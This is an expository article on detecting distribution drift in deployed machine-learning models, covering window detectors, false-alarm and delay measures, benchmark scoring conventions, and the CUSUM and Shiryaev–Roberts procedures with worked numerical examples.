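# Detection power and false alarms when monitoring deployed machine-learning systems for change

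## Watching a deployed model for change

Change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with deciding whether the process behind a series of observations has changed. Manufacturers use it for quality control, and network operators use it to spot intrusions. It also applies to deployed machine-learning models. Such a model learns a rule from stored examples, and its developers estimate its accuracy on examples held back from training. The estimate applies to live use only while new data follow the same probability distribution as the stored data. Researchers call a change in that distribution drift. A drift detector reads the live data one observation at a time and raises an alarm when the distribution seems to have changed.

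### A classifier at a new hospital

A well-studied case comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with drift from real applications. One dataset contains 455,954 small images of tissue slides from five hospitals. Koh and colleagues trained a standard classifier on images from some of the hospitals to detect whether an image shows tumour. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the same hospitals and 70.3% on images from a hospital outside the training data. Part of this gap may reflect harder slides at the new hospital, because the two figures come from different test images. Accuracy also varied between repeated runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 6 points.

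Hospitals stain tissue differently and use different scanners, and newer models remain sensitive to these differences. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten large models that had learned general features of tissue images. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the wrong type from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer diagnosis, cites a later comparison of 20 models in which none was fully robust.

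The classifier outputs a tumour probability for every image in the same format whether it is right or wrong, so nothing in its ordinary operation signals the loss of accuracy. To count the errors, a hospital needs a pathologist to supply the correct answers, which is often the work the classifier was supposed to save. In other applications the correct answer arrives without extra effort, but months later. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, point out that when feedback is late, a model can deteriorate unnoticed while the damage accumulates.

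### The change-point problem

Cobb and colleagues state the task formally. Let Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and so on be independent observations, and let τ be an unknown time, the change point:

- for t < τ, the observation Z_t follows a distribution p;
- for t ≥ τ, it follows a different distribution q.

If the change never happens, τ is infinite. After each observation, the detector must decide from the data so far whether the change has already happened, that is, whether τ ≤ t. An alarm before τ is a false alarm. In the hospital case, p describes images from the training hospitals and q describes images from the new one. The developers know neither distribution exactly. They have a large stored sample from p, but usually no sample from q and no firm idea of what the change will look like.

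Modeling change as a single jump from p to q is a simplification. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, distinguish this abrupt drift from slower forms. In incremental drift, the distribution moves smoothly. In gradual drift, observations come from both the old and new distributions for a while, as would happen if a hospital replaced its scanners one by one. Old distributions can also return, as with the seasons. Assuming that observations are independent is also a simplification, since images from one slide resemble each other more than images from different patients do.

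### What inputs, outputs and errors can reveal

The joint distribution of an input X (the image) and its label Y (tumour or normal) can be written as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) is how common each input is and P(Y | X) is how likely each label is for a given input. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to an open-source library of detectors, uses this split to name the kinds of drift. Covariate drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). Label drift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of each label, while P(X | Y) stays the same. These kinds can overlap. During a pneumonia outbreak, the disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change, so this is label drift. It is also concept drift, because a patient with a cough is now more likely to have pneumonia.

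An operator can monitor the inputs, the model's outputs, or its errors once labels arrive.

| What the operator monitors | Inputs change, relation to label does not | Relation changes, inputs do not | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Detectable, whether harmful or not | Not detectable | None |
| Outputs | Detectable if the outputs shift | Not detectable while the model stays the same | None |
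| Errors | Detectable if the error rate changes | Detectable if the error rate changes | Needed, often late |

Input monitoring requires no labels, but inputs can change without harming the model's performance. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, applied a newer model to the same hospital data. They took 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of two hospitals with other scanners and measured each batch's distance from a reference set. On two common distance measures, batches from both hospitals were roughly 25 times as far away as ordinary batches from the reference hospitals, so an input monitor would have raised an alarm at both. The model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one) fell by about 0.25 at one of the two hospitals but rose slightly at the other. A third distance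 measure was about twice as large at the hospital where the AUC rose as at the one where it fell.

The opposite failure occurs when only the relation between input and label changes. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, built a simulator from a survey on mental health in technology jobs, where a classifier predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment. Over 20 steps, they halved the strength of the link between "my condition interferes with my work" and seeking treatment, without changing the inputs. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but three families of monitors for the data distribution gave no reliable alarm. The simulation shows that these monitors can miss such drift, but not how often real drift leaves the inputs unchanged.

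Monitoring outputs does not remove this blind spot. A fixed model computes its outputs from its inputs, so if the input distribution stays the same, the output distribution does too. Output monitoring can help separate harmful from harmless changes in the inputs. Guan and Zhou measured confidence as the average distance of the predicted tumour probabilities from 0.5. Confidence fell in every batch from the hospital where accuracy declined and rose in every batch from the other hospital. However, two hospitals are limited evidence for a general rule, and a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

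Monitoring outputs can also reveal changes to the model itself. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes monitoring an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. Updates to the product are often unannounced, and the researchers monitored the drafts together with clinicians' edits. The change they detected after one update was an improvement in at least some respects, because the drafts became more concise and clinicians less often had to restructure them or delete irrelevant content.

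Errors are the most direct evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. The operator picks a loss, such as the error rate, and a tolerance, and their method alerts the operator only when there is enough statistical evidence that the loss exceeds its earlier level by more than the tolerance. The method works for both covariate and concept drift, but is less suitable for an operator who wants to know about the change itself. Hinder and colleagues note that monitoring a model's loss reveals only drift that affects the loss, and a failing sensor may not affect it at first.

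The larger difficulty is the delay in getting labels. Lafrance and colleagues simulated drift with 300 observations a day and an alarm set to go off when precision had dropped by more than 0.05. The alarm came at step 6 of the drift when labels were immediate and at step 10 when they were a week late. When labels were a month late, there was no alarm before the simulation ended, after roughly five weeks.

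### One step of a simple detector

Most detectors for this setting compare a reference set, which is a stored sample from before deployment, with a sliding window of the most recent W observations. When a new observation enters the window, the oldest leaves. From the window and the reference set, the detector computes a test statistic, a number that tends to grow after a change. If the statistic exceeds a fixed threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

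The simplest statistic is the distance between the recent mean and the reference mean. Suppose software reduces each tissue image to its colour intensity, scaled so that the reference set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that intensity is normally distributed and the window holds W = 8 images. While nothing has changed, the mean of eight independent values has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√8, or about 0.35. It lies more than 1.96 of these standard deviations, or about 0.69, from 0 only 5% of the time, so a threshold of 0.69 gives a single test a false-positive rate of 5%.

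Suppose the window contains 0.4, −0.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.2, 1.3, 0.7 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.60, which is below the threshold of 0.69, so the detector raises no alarm. The next image has intensity 1.6, which replaces the oldest value, 0.4. The mean rises to 0.75 and the detector raises an alarm. The operator cannot tell from the alarm alone whether the intensity has really changed or a few dark slides happened to arrive together.

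Window length strongly affects detection power. If the true mean moves to 0.5, a window that holds only new images exceeds the threshold in about 29% of single tests. A window of 32 new images, with the threshold adjusted to keep the 5% rate, exceeds it in about 81%. But the longer window takes four times as long to fill with new data, so it responds more slowly to a severe change that a short window would have caught at once.

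The choice of statistic limits which changes a detector can find. A comparison of means cannot reliably detect a change that makes intensities more variable but leaves their average the same. For images and text, developers therefore tend to use statistics that compare whole distributions, such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from pairwise similarities between observations. They usually apply it to a short numerical summary of each image or text, as Cobb and colleagues did in an experiment on the hospital scans.

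### Why repeated tests differ from a single test

A false-positive rate of 5% applies to a single test. A monitor runs a test after every observation, or at least every day, so the probability of at least one false alarm grows over time. If a hospital tests each day's images separately, so that the tests are independent, it can expect 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms over 30 days without any change. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. After 90 days without change it is 99%, and a monitor that runs indefinitely is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

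The same problem arises when a monitor tests many features at once. Lafrance and colleagues compared 22 input features with the reference data at each of 21 steps. At least one feature exceeded the alert level at 14 of those steps, although the inputs had not changed. They attribute these alerts to sampling noise.

The hospital could reduce false alarms by making each test stricter. To keep the total probability of a false alarm over 30 daily tests below 5%, it could set the false-alarm probability of each test to 5%/30, or about 0.17%. In the example with eight images, this raises the threshold from 0.69 to 1.11, and the chance that one test detects a shift of the mean to 0.5 drops from 29% to about 4%. This method also requires a fixed number of tests, which a monitor without an end date does not have.

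When windows overlap, the results of successive tests are strongly correlated. Two successive windows of eight images, for example, share seven images. Cobb and colleagues explain that if the first test raised no alarm, the second has less than its nominal 5% chance of raising a false one. False alarms are disproportionately likely soon after the first window has filled and less likely later, when the actual rate is below the nominal one by an amount the operator does not know. The arithmetic for independent tests therefore does not apply, and Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that a correction that ignores the dependence makes the monitor too conservative. Detectors for continuous use need thresholds designed for the whole sequence of tests.

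### Competing demands

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones. Researchers describe this trade-off with the expected run time, which is the mean number of observations until a false alarm if no change occurs, and the detection delay, which is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. A detector has high power if it alarms much more readily after a change than before it.

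A low false-alarm rate is of limited use if the operator doesn't know what the rate is. An alarm on the third day is strong evidence of change if false alarms come once in ten years on average, but weak evidence if they come once a week. Cobb and colleagues observe that many methods guarantee only an upper limit on the false-positive rate, and that the actual rate is often orders of magnitude lower. Methods this conservative take longer to detect real changes.

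Computation limits the choice of statistic. The detector that compares means needs one addition and one subtraction to update its window. A statistic based on pairwise similarities must compare each new observation with the reference set, so every step takes more computation as the reference set grows.

Labels are often the scarcest resource. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a way to detect a rise in errors without any. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, argue that methods using no labels can guarantee a false-alarm rate only under hard-to-check assumptions about how well the model's stated probabilities match reality. They instead have the deployed model or a second model label a large batch of new data, then use a small number of true labels to estimate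 and remove the bias in the resulting error rate. The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the automatic labels are, but poor labels reduce the method's benefit, and someone still has to provide a few true labels in every round of monitoring.

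## How power is measured against false alarms

A detector reads observations until it raises its first alarm, at observation number T, which is random because the data are random. False-alarm measures describe T when the data never change, and delay measures describe T when the data change at observation τ. P∞ and E∞ denote probabilities and means in the first case, and E_τ denotes means in the second.

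### False alarms while nothing has changed

The expected run time is E∞[T], and its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per observation. A detector with an expected run time of 5,000 observations raises one false alarm per 5,000 observations on average, if the operator restarts it after each alarm.

Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, compares three requirements that a designer can impose:

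- E∞[T] ≥ γ: the expected run time is at least γ.
- P∞(T ≤ H) ≤ α: the chance of a false alarm within the first H observations is at most α.
- P∞(T < ∞) ≤ α: the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

A limit on the false-alarm probability, P∞(T < ∞), is much stricter than a target for the run time. Song gives the example of independent tests that each raise a false alarm with probability 1/γ. The mean wait for an alarm is exactly γ, which meets the run-time target, but a false alarm is certain eventually, as with the hospital's daily tests. A detector whose false-alarm probability is at most 5% has at least a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm, so its expected run time is infinite and meets any target.

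### Delay after a change

The delay of a single alarm is T − τ, but its mean depends on when the change comes and on what the detector read before it. Pollak's measure takes the worst change point:

sup_τ E_τ[T − τ | T ≥ τ]

For each possible τ, this is the mean delay over the runs in which no false alarm came first. Lorden's measure also takes the worst history before the change:

sup_τ ess sup E_τ[(T − τ + 1)⁺ | Z₁, …, Z_{τ−1}]

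Here "ess sup" means the largest value over all histories except those with probability zero. The "+1" counts the first changed observation as one step, and the superscript plus sets the delay to zero if an alarm came before the change. Tajer and Heydari (2026) explain in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* that both measures use the worst-case change point, but only Lorden's also uses the worst-case data before the change.

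The colour-intensity detector from the previous section raises an alarm when the mean of the last eight images is more than 0.69 from zero. How quickly it detects a change therefore depends partly on the images just before the change. If the images before a rise in intensity happened to be pale, with a mean of −0.6, the new, darker images must offset them before the mean can cross the upper threshold. Pollak's measure averages over such histories, while Lorden's uses the worst case.

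When the change occurs can matter even more. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *CD-MOA*, simulated a classifier whose error rate started at 20% and later began to rise by 0.01 percentage points per observation. They tested several detectors, including DDM (drift detection method), which raises an alarm when the error rate climbs well above its lowest earlier value. DDM's mean delay was 2,557 observations when the rise began after 10,000 observations, and 42,150 when it began after 1,000,000. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter on data streams, explains that DDM computes the error rate over all observations since the last detected change, so new errors raise the rate more slowly after a long stable period. Measuring the mean delay only at an early change point would not reveal this weakness.

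In some applications a late alarm is no more useful than a missed one. Tajer and Heydari therefore study a different goal, the probability that the alarm comes within a fixed number of observations after the change. They still control false alarms through the expected run time.

Mean delay can also fail as a measure of power when a designer limits the false-alarm probability, because it can be infinite. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) considers detectors for which any distribution in a large class could be the normal one, including the distribution that follows the change. If all the data came from that later distribution, the detector would have to never raise an alarm, with high probability. A stream that changes after finitely many observations differs from this one only at its beginning. If the two distributions give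 positive probability to the same events, there is therefore still some chance that the detector never raises an alarm, which makes the mean delay infinite. The paper instead gives limits that the delay stays below with high probability.

### A worked example and two combined scores

For example, a detector might run an independent test on every observation, where each test raises an alarm with probability 1/5,000 before the change and 1/50 after it. The wait for an alarm has a geometric distribution, whose mean is one divided by the alarm probability, so the expected run time before a false alarm is 5,000 observations and the mean delay is 50, counting the first changed observation as one. The chance of a false alarm within 1,000 observations is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 18%. The chance of detecting the change within 100 observations is 1 − (1 − 1/50)¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Because no test depends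 on earlier data, Pollak's and Lorden's measures agree if both count delay the same way.

A simple way to combine run time and delay is the relative reduction:

relative reduction = (expected run time − delay) / expected run time

In the example it is (5,000 − 50)/5,000, or 99%. A detector that raises alarms at random scores about 0%, because it takes as long to raise an alarm after a change as before one.

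Bifet and colleagues proposed a related score, the mean time ratio:

mean time ratio = (mean time between false alarms / mean time to detection) × (1 − missed detection rate)

The missed detection rate is the share of changes that trigger no alarm. In the example, the detector eventually finds every change, so the mean time ratio is 5,000/50 = 100. When detectors miss no changes, the relative reduction equals one minus the reciprocal of the mean time ratio, so the two scores rank detectors identically.

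Neither score reveals the absolute delay. A slower detector with an alarm probability of 1/1,000,000 before the change and 1/10,000 after it has the same scores:

| | Fast detector | Slow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Expected run time | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Mean delay | 50 | 10,000 |
| Relative reduction | 99% | 99% |
| Mean time ratio | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a false alarm within 1,000 observations | 18% | 0.1% |
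| Chance of detection within 100 observations | 87% | 1% |

At a hospital that scans 1,000 images a day, the fast detector would raise a false alarm about every five days and detect a change within the first 50 changed images on average. The slow detector would raise a false alarm about every 2.7 years, but the classifier would process changed images for ten days before the detector detected the change.

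Which detector is more useful depends on how often changes occur, and neither score includes this base rate. Suppose a change comes once per 50,000 observations, and the operator updates the reference set after each true alarm. The fast detector then gives about 50,000/5,000 = 10 false alarms for each true one, so only one alarm in eleven is true, even though each test is a hundred times more likely to raise an alarm after a change than before it. The slow detector gives about one false alarm for every 25 true ones, but with it the model runs on changed data about a fifth of the time, compared with 0.1% with the fast detector.

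The mean time ratio has a further weakness when a detector misses changes, because the mean time to detection covers only the changes it finds. Bifet and colleagues also tested ADWIN, which keeps a window of varying length and drops the older part when its average differs clearly from that of the newer part. For a rise in errors that began after 10,000 observations, ADWIN detected every change with a mean delay of 1,063 observations, for a ratio of 5,003. When the rise began after 1,000 observations, ADWIN detected only 13% of the changes, with a mean delay of 111 observations on those, but its ratio was higher, at 6,150.

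### Why the mean run time is not enough

Detectors with the same expected run time can differ greatly in how likely they are to raise an early false alarm. For example, a detector could raise a false alarm at the first observation with probability 1/2 and otherwise at observation 9,999. Its expected run time is (1 + 9,999)/2 = 5,000, the same as the fast detector's. But its chance of a false alarm within 1,000 observations is 50%, compared with 18% for the fast detector.

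The risk of a false alarm can also rise during a run. If the alarm time is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n, its mean is (n + 1)/2, so n = 9,999 again gives an expected run time of 5,000. The chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 observations is then only 10%. But the chance of one at the next observation, given none so far, rises from 1/9,999 at the start to 1/999 after 9,000 observations.

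Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, warns that a detector can meet a target for the mean number of observations before a false alarm and still have a high chance of raising one early. One safeguard is to require that the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations be at most t/b for every t, where b is the target mean. With b = 5,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 observations can be at most 20%. Ramdas proves that e-detectors, a class of detectors, always meet this limit.

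Meeting the limit does not guarantee meeting the run-time target. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of an alarm time uniform on 1 to b, which meets the limit at every t but has a mean of (b + 1)/2, about half the target. A designer who checks the limit at fixed horizons therefore also needs to check the expected run time against the target.

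Bunching is common in practice. Besides the early false alarms of sliding windows, Cobb and colleagues point to detectors that let evidence accumulate indefinitely, which are more likely to raise false alarms late in the stream. They propose a constant rate as the ideal. If the desired run time is μ, the chance of a false alarm at each step, given none so far, should always be 1/μ. T then has a geometric distribution, which is memoryless:

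P∞(T > s + t | T > s) = P∞(T > t)

When the probability of a false alarm is the same at every observation, a detector that has raised no alarm for a year is as likely to raise a false one tomorrow as it was on its first day. The mean number of observations until a false alarm, μ, then determines every other false-alarm figure, since the chance of a false alarm within m observations is 1 − (1 − 1/μ)^m. Cobb and colleagues vary the threshold over time to try to keep the probability at each observation constant.

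Some classical detectors come close to the ideal without such thresholds. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2009) show in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* that the run times of these detectors approach an exponential distribution, the continuous counterpart of the geometric, as the threshold rises, so the mean is an adequate summary.

*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) uses this approximation for a detector that monitors heart attack patients. At one threshold, the detector was expected to run for about 180 measurements before a false alarm, so the chance of a false alarm within 60 measurements was 1 − exp(−60/180), or 28%. Among patients who survived, 39% had an alarm within their first 60 measurements. At a higher threshold, the expected run was about 1,203 measurements and the calculated chance was 5%, but 23% of survivors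 had an alarm within their first 60 measurements. The paper concludes that potassium levels change in survivors too, though less than in patients who die. Imperfect modeling of the measurements could also produce more alarms than calculated, and the alarm counts alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Another approach is to limit false alarms locally. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes a measure based on the highest chance of a false alarm in any block of m successive observations, given no alarm before the block. With m = 1,000, this chance is 18% for the fast detector wherever the block starts, but for the alarm time uniform on 1 to 9,999 it reaches 100% in the last block. *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008), a reply to the statistician Yajun Mei, had already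 called for local limits, arguing that detection is itself local.

### Comparing delays at equal run times

Lowering the threshold shortens both the delay and the run time, so a delay means little unless the run time is known. The simulation by Bifet and colleagues shows that comparing delays alone can be very misleading. An EWMA chart, which monitors a moving average that gives recent errors more weight, detected the rise in errors after 226 observations on average, compared with 1,063 for ADWIN. But they had set the chart for a run time of 400, and it raised an alarm every 375 observations when there was no change. Its relative reduction was therefore only 40%. ADWIN raised a false alarm about once in 5.3 million observations, for a relative reduction of 99.98%.

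These figures do not show which method would be faster at the same false-alarm rate. To find out, a researcher would have to adjust both thresholds until the run times matched, for example at 5,000, and then compare the delays. The mean time ratio cannot replace this comparison because, for well-designed detectors, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run time. Raising the threshold therefore keeps increasing the ratio, even when the delay becomes unacceptably long.

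Matching run times is difficult when the actual run time is unknown, as it is for most detectors. Cobb and colleagues note that researchers instead commonly try various thresholds, count correct and incorrect decisions at each, and compare summary curves. Few studies check whether a user could obtain a desired run time in practice.

### Precision, recall and the acceptance window

Many machine-learning studies score alarms as they would score the outputs of a classifier. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of changes that the detector finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

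F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To use these measures, researchers must decide which alarms belong to which change. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) set an acceptance window around each change. An alarm inside the window is a true positive, an alarm outside every window is a false positive, and a change with no alarm in its window is a false negative. They do not count true negatives, because a stream has unlimited moments without a change. Earlier work credited any alarm that came before the next change, so a detector could get a perfect F1 score despite an unacceptable delay.

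The fast detector's recall rises with the length of the window, from 64% with 50 observations to 87% with 100 and 98% with 200. Precision also depends on how often changes occur. With a window of 100 and one change per 50,000 observations, the fast detector's precision is about 8% and its F1 about 0.14. With one change per 5,000 observations, the same detector has a precision of about 44% and an F1 of about 0.58. F1 scores from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if both the windows and the frequency of changes are similar.

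Studies also differ in how they count repeated alarms for the same change. Bifet and colleagues count every alarm between the first correct one and the next change as false. Cerqueira and colleagues count further alarms within the window as true positives, but also report an "episode recall" that counts each change once. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) count repeated alarms as neither true nor false positives.

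Even the term "false alarm rate" has several definitions. Bifet and colleagues define it as the reciprocal of the mean time between false alarms, Cerqueira and colleagues as the number of false alarms per chosen unit of time, and Iovine and colleagues as the share of non-repeated alarms that are false. With a window of 100 and one change per 50,000 observations, the fast detector's false alarm rate would be 0.0002 by the first definition and about 0.92 by the last.

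### Accuracy as a substitute for known change points

Real data rarely come with known change points, so many studies replace the classifier after every alarm and judge the detector by the resulting accuracy. Bifet (2017), in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, objects that a method can improve accuracy in this setup without detecting any change. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, reports that in Bifet's experiments, rebuilding the classifier each time a fixed number of observations had arrived gave better accuracy than using any of the detectors tested.

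Bifet attributes the effect to dependence over time. For instance, if successive observations tend to have the same label, a classifier trained only on the latest ones can do well by repeating recent labels. Replacing the classifier often then helps whether or not the distribution has changed.

The earlier experiments by Bifet and colleagues fit this explanation. The EWMA chart had a mean time ratio of only about 2 in most of their simulations, yet it gave the highest accuracy on both real datasets. On 581,012 records of forest cover, it raised 6,435 alarms, about one per 90 records, and accuracy was 90.2%. The Page-Hinkley test, which tracks the cumulative deviation of the errors, raised 117 alarms, and accuracy was 80.1%. Some of this difference may arise because the EWMA chart, unlike the Page-Hinkley test, had a warning stage that began collecting training data for the new classifier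 before the alarm. The true change points in these data are unknown, so the number of false alarms among the 6,435 can't be determined.

Komorniczak compared measures of detection quality with classifier accuracy, using synthetic data with known change points. The main experiment used 500 streams of 100,000 observations each, with between 3 and 25 sudden changes. The detector raised alarms at random, and each alarm led to a new classifier. Higher accuracy correlated most clearly with fewer missed changes. It also correlated, more weakly, with a higher false-alarm rate and with alarms further from the nearest change.

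The weaker correlations deserve caution. Accuracy rose with both the false-alarm rate and the mean time between false alarms, which is hard to reconcile because each is the reciprocal of the other. Random alarms may also behave differently from those of a real detector. The link between accuracy and missed changes is easy to explain, because a classifier that is not replaced after a harmful change keeps making errors. But even that link nearly vanished with two of the seven data generators Komorniczak tried, whose changes barely affected accuracy.

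### The effect of the learner on a detector's score

Detectors that monitor errors depend on the model that makes them. Iovine and colleagues ran three detectors on one synthetic stream with gradual changes, using the errors of three different learners. Naive Bayes is a simple probabilistic classifier, a Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and an adaptive Hoeffding tree also replaces branches that have become inaccurate. The results for DDM were:

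| Learner | Mean time between false alarms | Mean time to detection | Changes missed | Mean time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 238,456 | 2,688.7 | 6 of 9 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 1,408.3 | 711.2 | 4 of 9 | 1.1 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 23,130 | 358.0 | 7 of 9 | 14.4 |

Iovine and colleagues round the miss rates to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. The table gives the unrounded fractions that reproduce their ratios.

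The ranking of the detectors also changed. DDM had the highest ratio with Naive Bayes, but CUSUM, which adds up deviations from the normal error level, had the highest with both trees, reaching 40.4 with the ordinary Hoeffding tree. A detector chosen from a benchmark that used only one learner could therefore perform poorly with another.

The small number of changes makes these ratios imprecise. With the adaptive tree, DDM's mean time to detection comes from only two detected changes, and one more detection would have raised the share of changes it detected from 22% to 33%. The ratio is undefined when a detector raises fewer than two false alarms, so an excellent detector may receive no score.

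Iovine and colleagues propose a score between 0 and 1. They multiply the share of changes detected, the share of non-repeated alarms that are correct, and one minus the ratio of the mean delay to the acceptance window. With a window of 100 observations, the fast detector from the worked example would score about 0.045 if changes came once per 50,000 observations and about 0.25 if they came once per 5,000.

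## Proofs when both distributions are known

Any required run time sets a minimum detection delay. Statisticians know this minimum most precisely when the designer knows both p, the distribution before the change, and q, the distribution after it. Operators rarely know q, but the minimum still applies to them, because a detector that must learn about q from the data cannot have a shorter worst-case delay than the best detector built for q.

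Suppose a classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, and the operator learns after every prediction whether it was right. Each observation Z_t is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction.

### Evidence per observation

The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly one observation favours q over p:

ℓ_t = log( q(Z_t) / p(Z_t) )

Here p(z) and q(z) are the probabilities of the value z before and after the change, or the densities if z is continuous. Logarithms are natural, so evidence is measured in nats. An error is twice as likely after the change, so it contributes log(0.10/0.05) = 0.693. A correct prediction is slightly less likely after the change, so it contributes log(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. If the observations are independent, these contributions add up, and about 13 correct predictions cancel one error.

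After the change, the average contribution is 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.0207 nats. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log( q(z) / p(z) )

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. Before the change, the average contribution is 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054 = −0.0167, and its absolute value is D(p‖q), the divergence in the other direction.

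### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Adding up all the evidence since monitoring began would make a late change slow to detect. After 10,000 observations without a change, the sum would be around −167. If the error rate then rose to 10%, it would take about 8,100 more observations just for the sum to return to zero.

The statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The detector starts with W₀ = 0 and repeats three steps:

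1. Add the new log-likelihood ratio to the previous sum.
2. If the result is negative, reset it to zero.
3. Raise an alarm if the sum has reached the threshold b.

The first two steps amount to W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t). Wang and Xie (2022) explain in *Sequential change-point detection* that W_t equals the largest total obtainable by starting the sum at any past observation. CUSUM therefore uses the change point that the data support best, without storing the data. Its sum covers all observations since the last reset, whereas a sliding window has a fixed length.

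The Shiryaev–Roberts detector combines the possible change points differently. It starts with R₀ = 0, updates

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) · q(Z_t) / p(Z_t)

and raises an alarm when R_t reaches a threshold A. Where CUSUM takes the maximum over possible change points, R_t is the sum of their likelihood ratios. The table follows both detectors through six predictions.

| Prediction | Log-likelihood ratio | CUSUM, W_t | Shiryaev–Roberts, R_t |
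|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.054 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Error | 0.693 | 0.69 | 3.89 |
| Correct | −0.054 | 0.64 | 4.64 |
| Correct | −0.054 | 0.59 | 5.34 |
| Error | 0.693 | 1.28 | 12.68 |
| Error | 0.693 | 1.97 | 27.36 |

At the last step, the best-supported change point is the second prediction, with a likelihood ratio of e^1.97, or 7.2. The other five possible change points contribute the remaining 20.2 of R_t.

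The sum has a Bayesian origin. Albert Shiryaev studied a change that is equally likely to occur at each observation, with a small probability, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the limit of his statistic as that probability goes to zero. In *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) cite a comparison in which CUSUM had the shorter mean delay for early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts for late ones.

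*Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (Wu and Yang, 2016) derives, in a few lines, a simple lower bound on each detector's mean time to a false alarm. Before the change, the likelihood ratio of one observation has mean 1 (in the example, 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1). Each update therefore adds exactly 1 to R_t on average, so the mean of R_t after t observations is t. Since R_t is at least A when Shiryaev–Roberts raises an alarm, the mean number of observations until a false alarm is at least A. CUSUM with threshold b cannot raise an alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts with threshold e^b, because the largest term of a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the sum. The mean number of observations until CUSUM raises a false alarm is therefore at least e^b.

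### Which detector is optimal under which measure

No detector with a required run time has the shortest mean delay for every change point. A designer can speed up detection of early changes by slowing detection of late ones, or the reverse. The optimality theorems therefore concern the worst-case delay, though they define it differently. They all apply to detectors with E∞[T] ≥ γ, where γ is the required run time.

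*Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) proved the first such result. Lorden measured delay for the worst change point and the worst data before it. By this measure, the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the shortest possible delay approaches 1 as γ grows. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) strengthened this to exact optimality, for small γ as well as large. If the designer sets the threshold so that CUSUM's expected run time equals γ, no other detector with that run time has a shorter delay by Lorden's measure.

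The reset explains why CUSUM does so well by this measure. The worst history leaves W_t at zero when the change arrives, and any other history leaves it above zero, and so closer to the threshold. Data from before the change can therefore never leave CUSUM with a deficit to make up, as pale images could for the window detector that compares means.

Whether Lorden's measure is the right worst case depends on what causes the change. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) obtains this measure by letting the time of the change depend in any way on the data so far, and shows that it is never smaller than Pollak's. Lorden's measure is appropriate when an attacker watches the stream and picks the worst moment, but it is stricter than necessary when a hospital replaces a scanner on a date unrelated to recent images.

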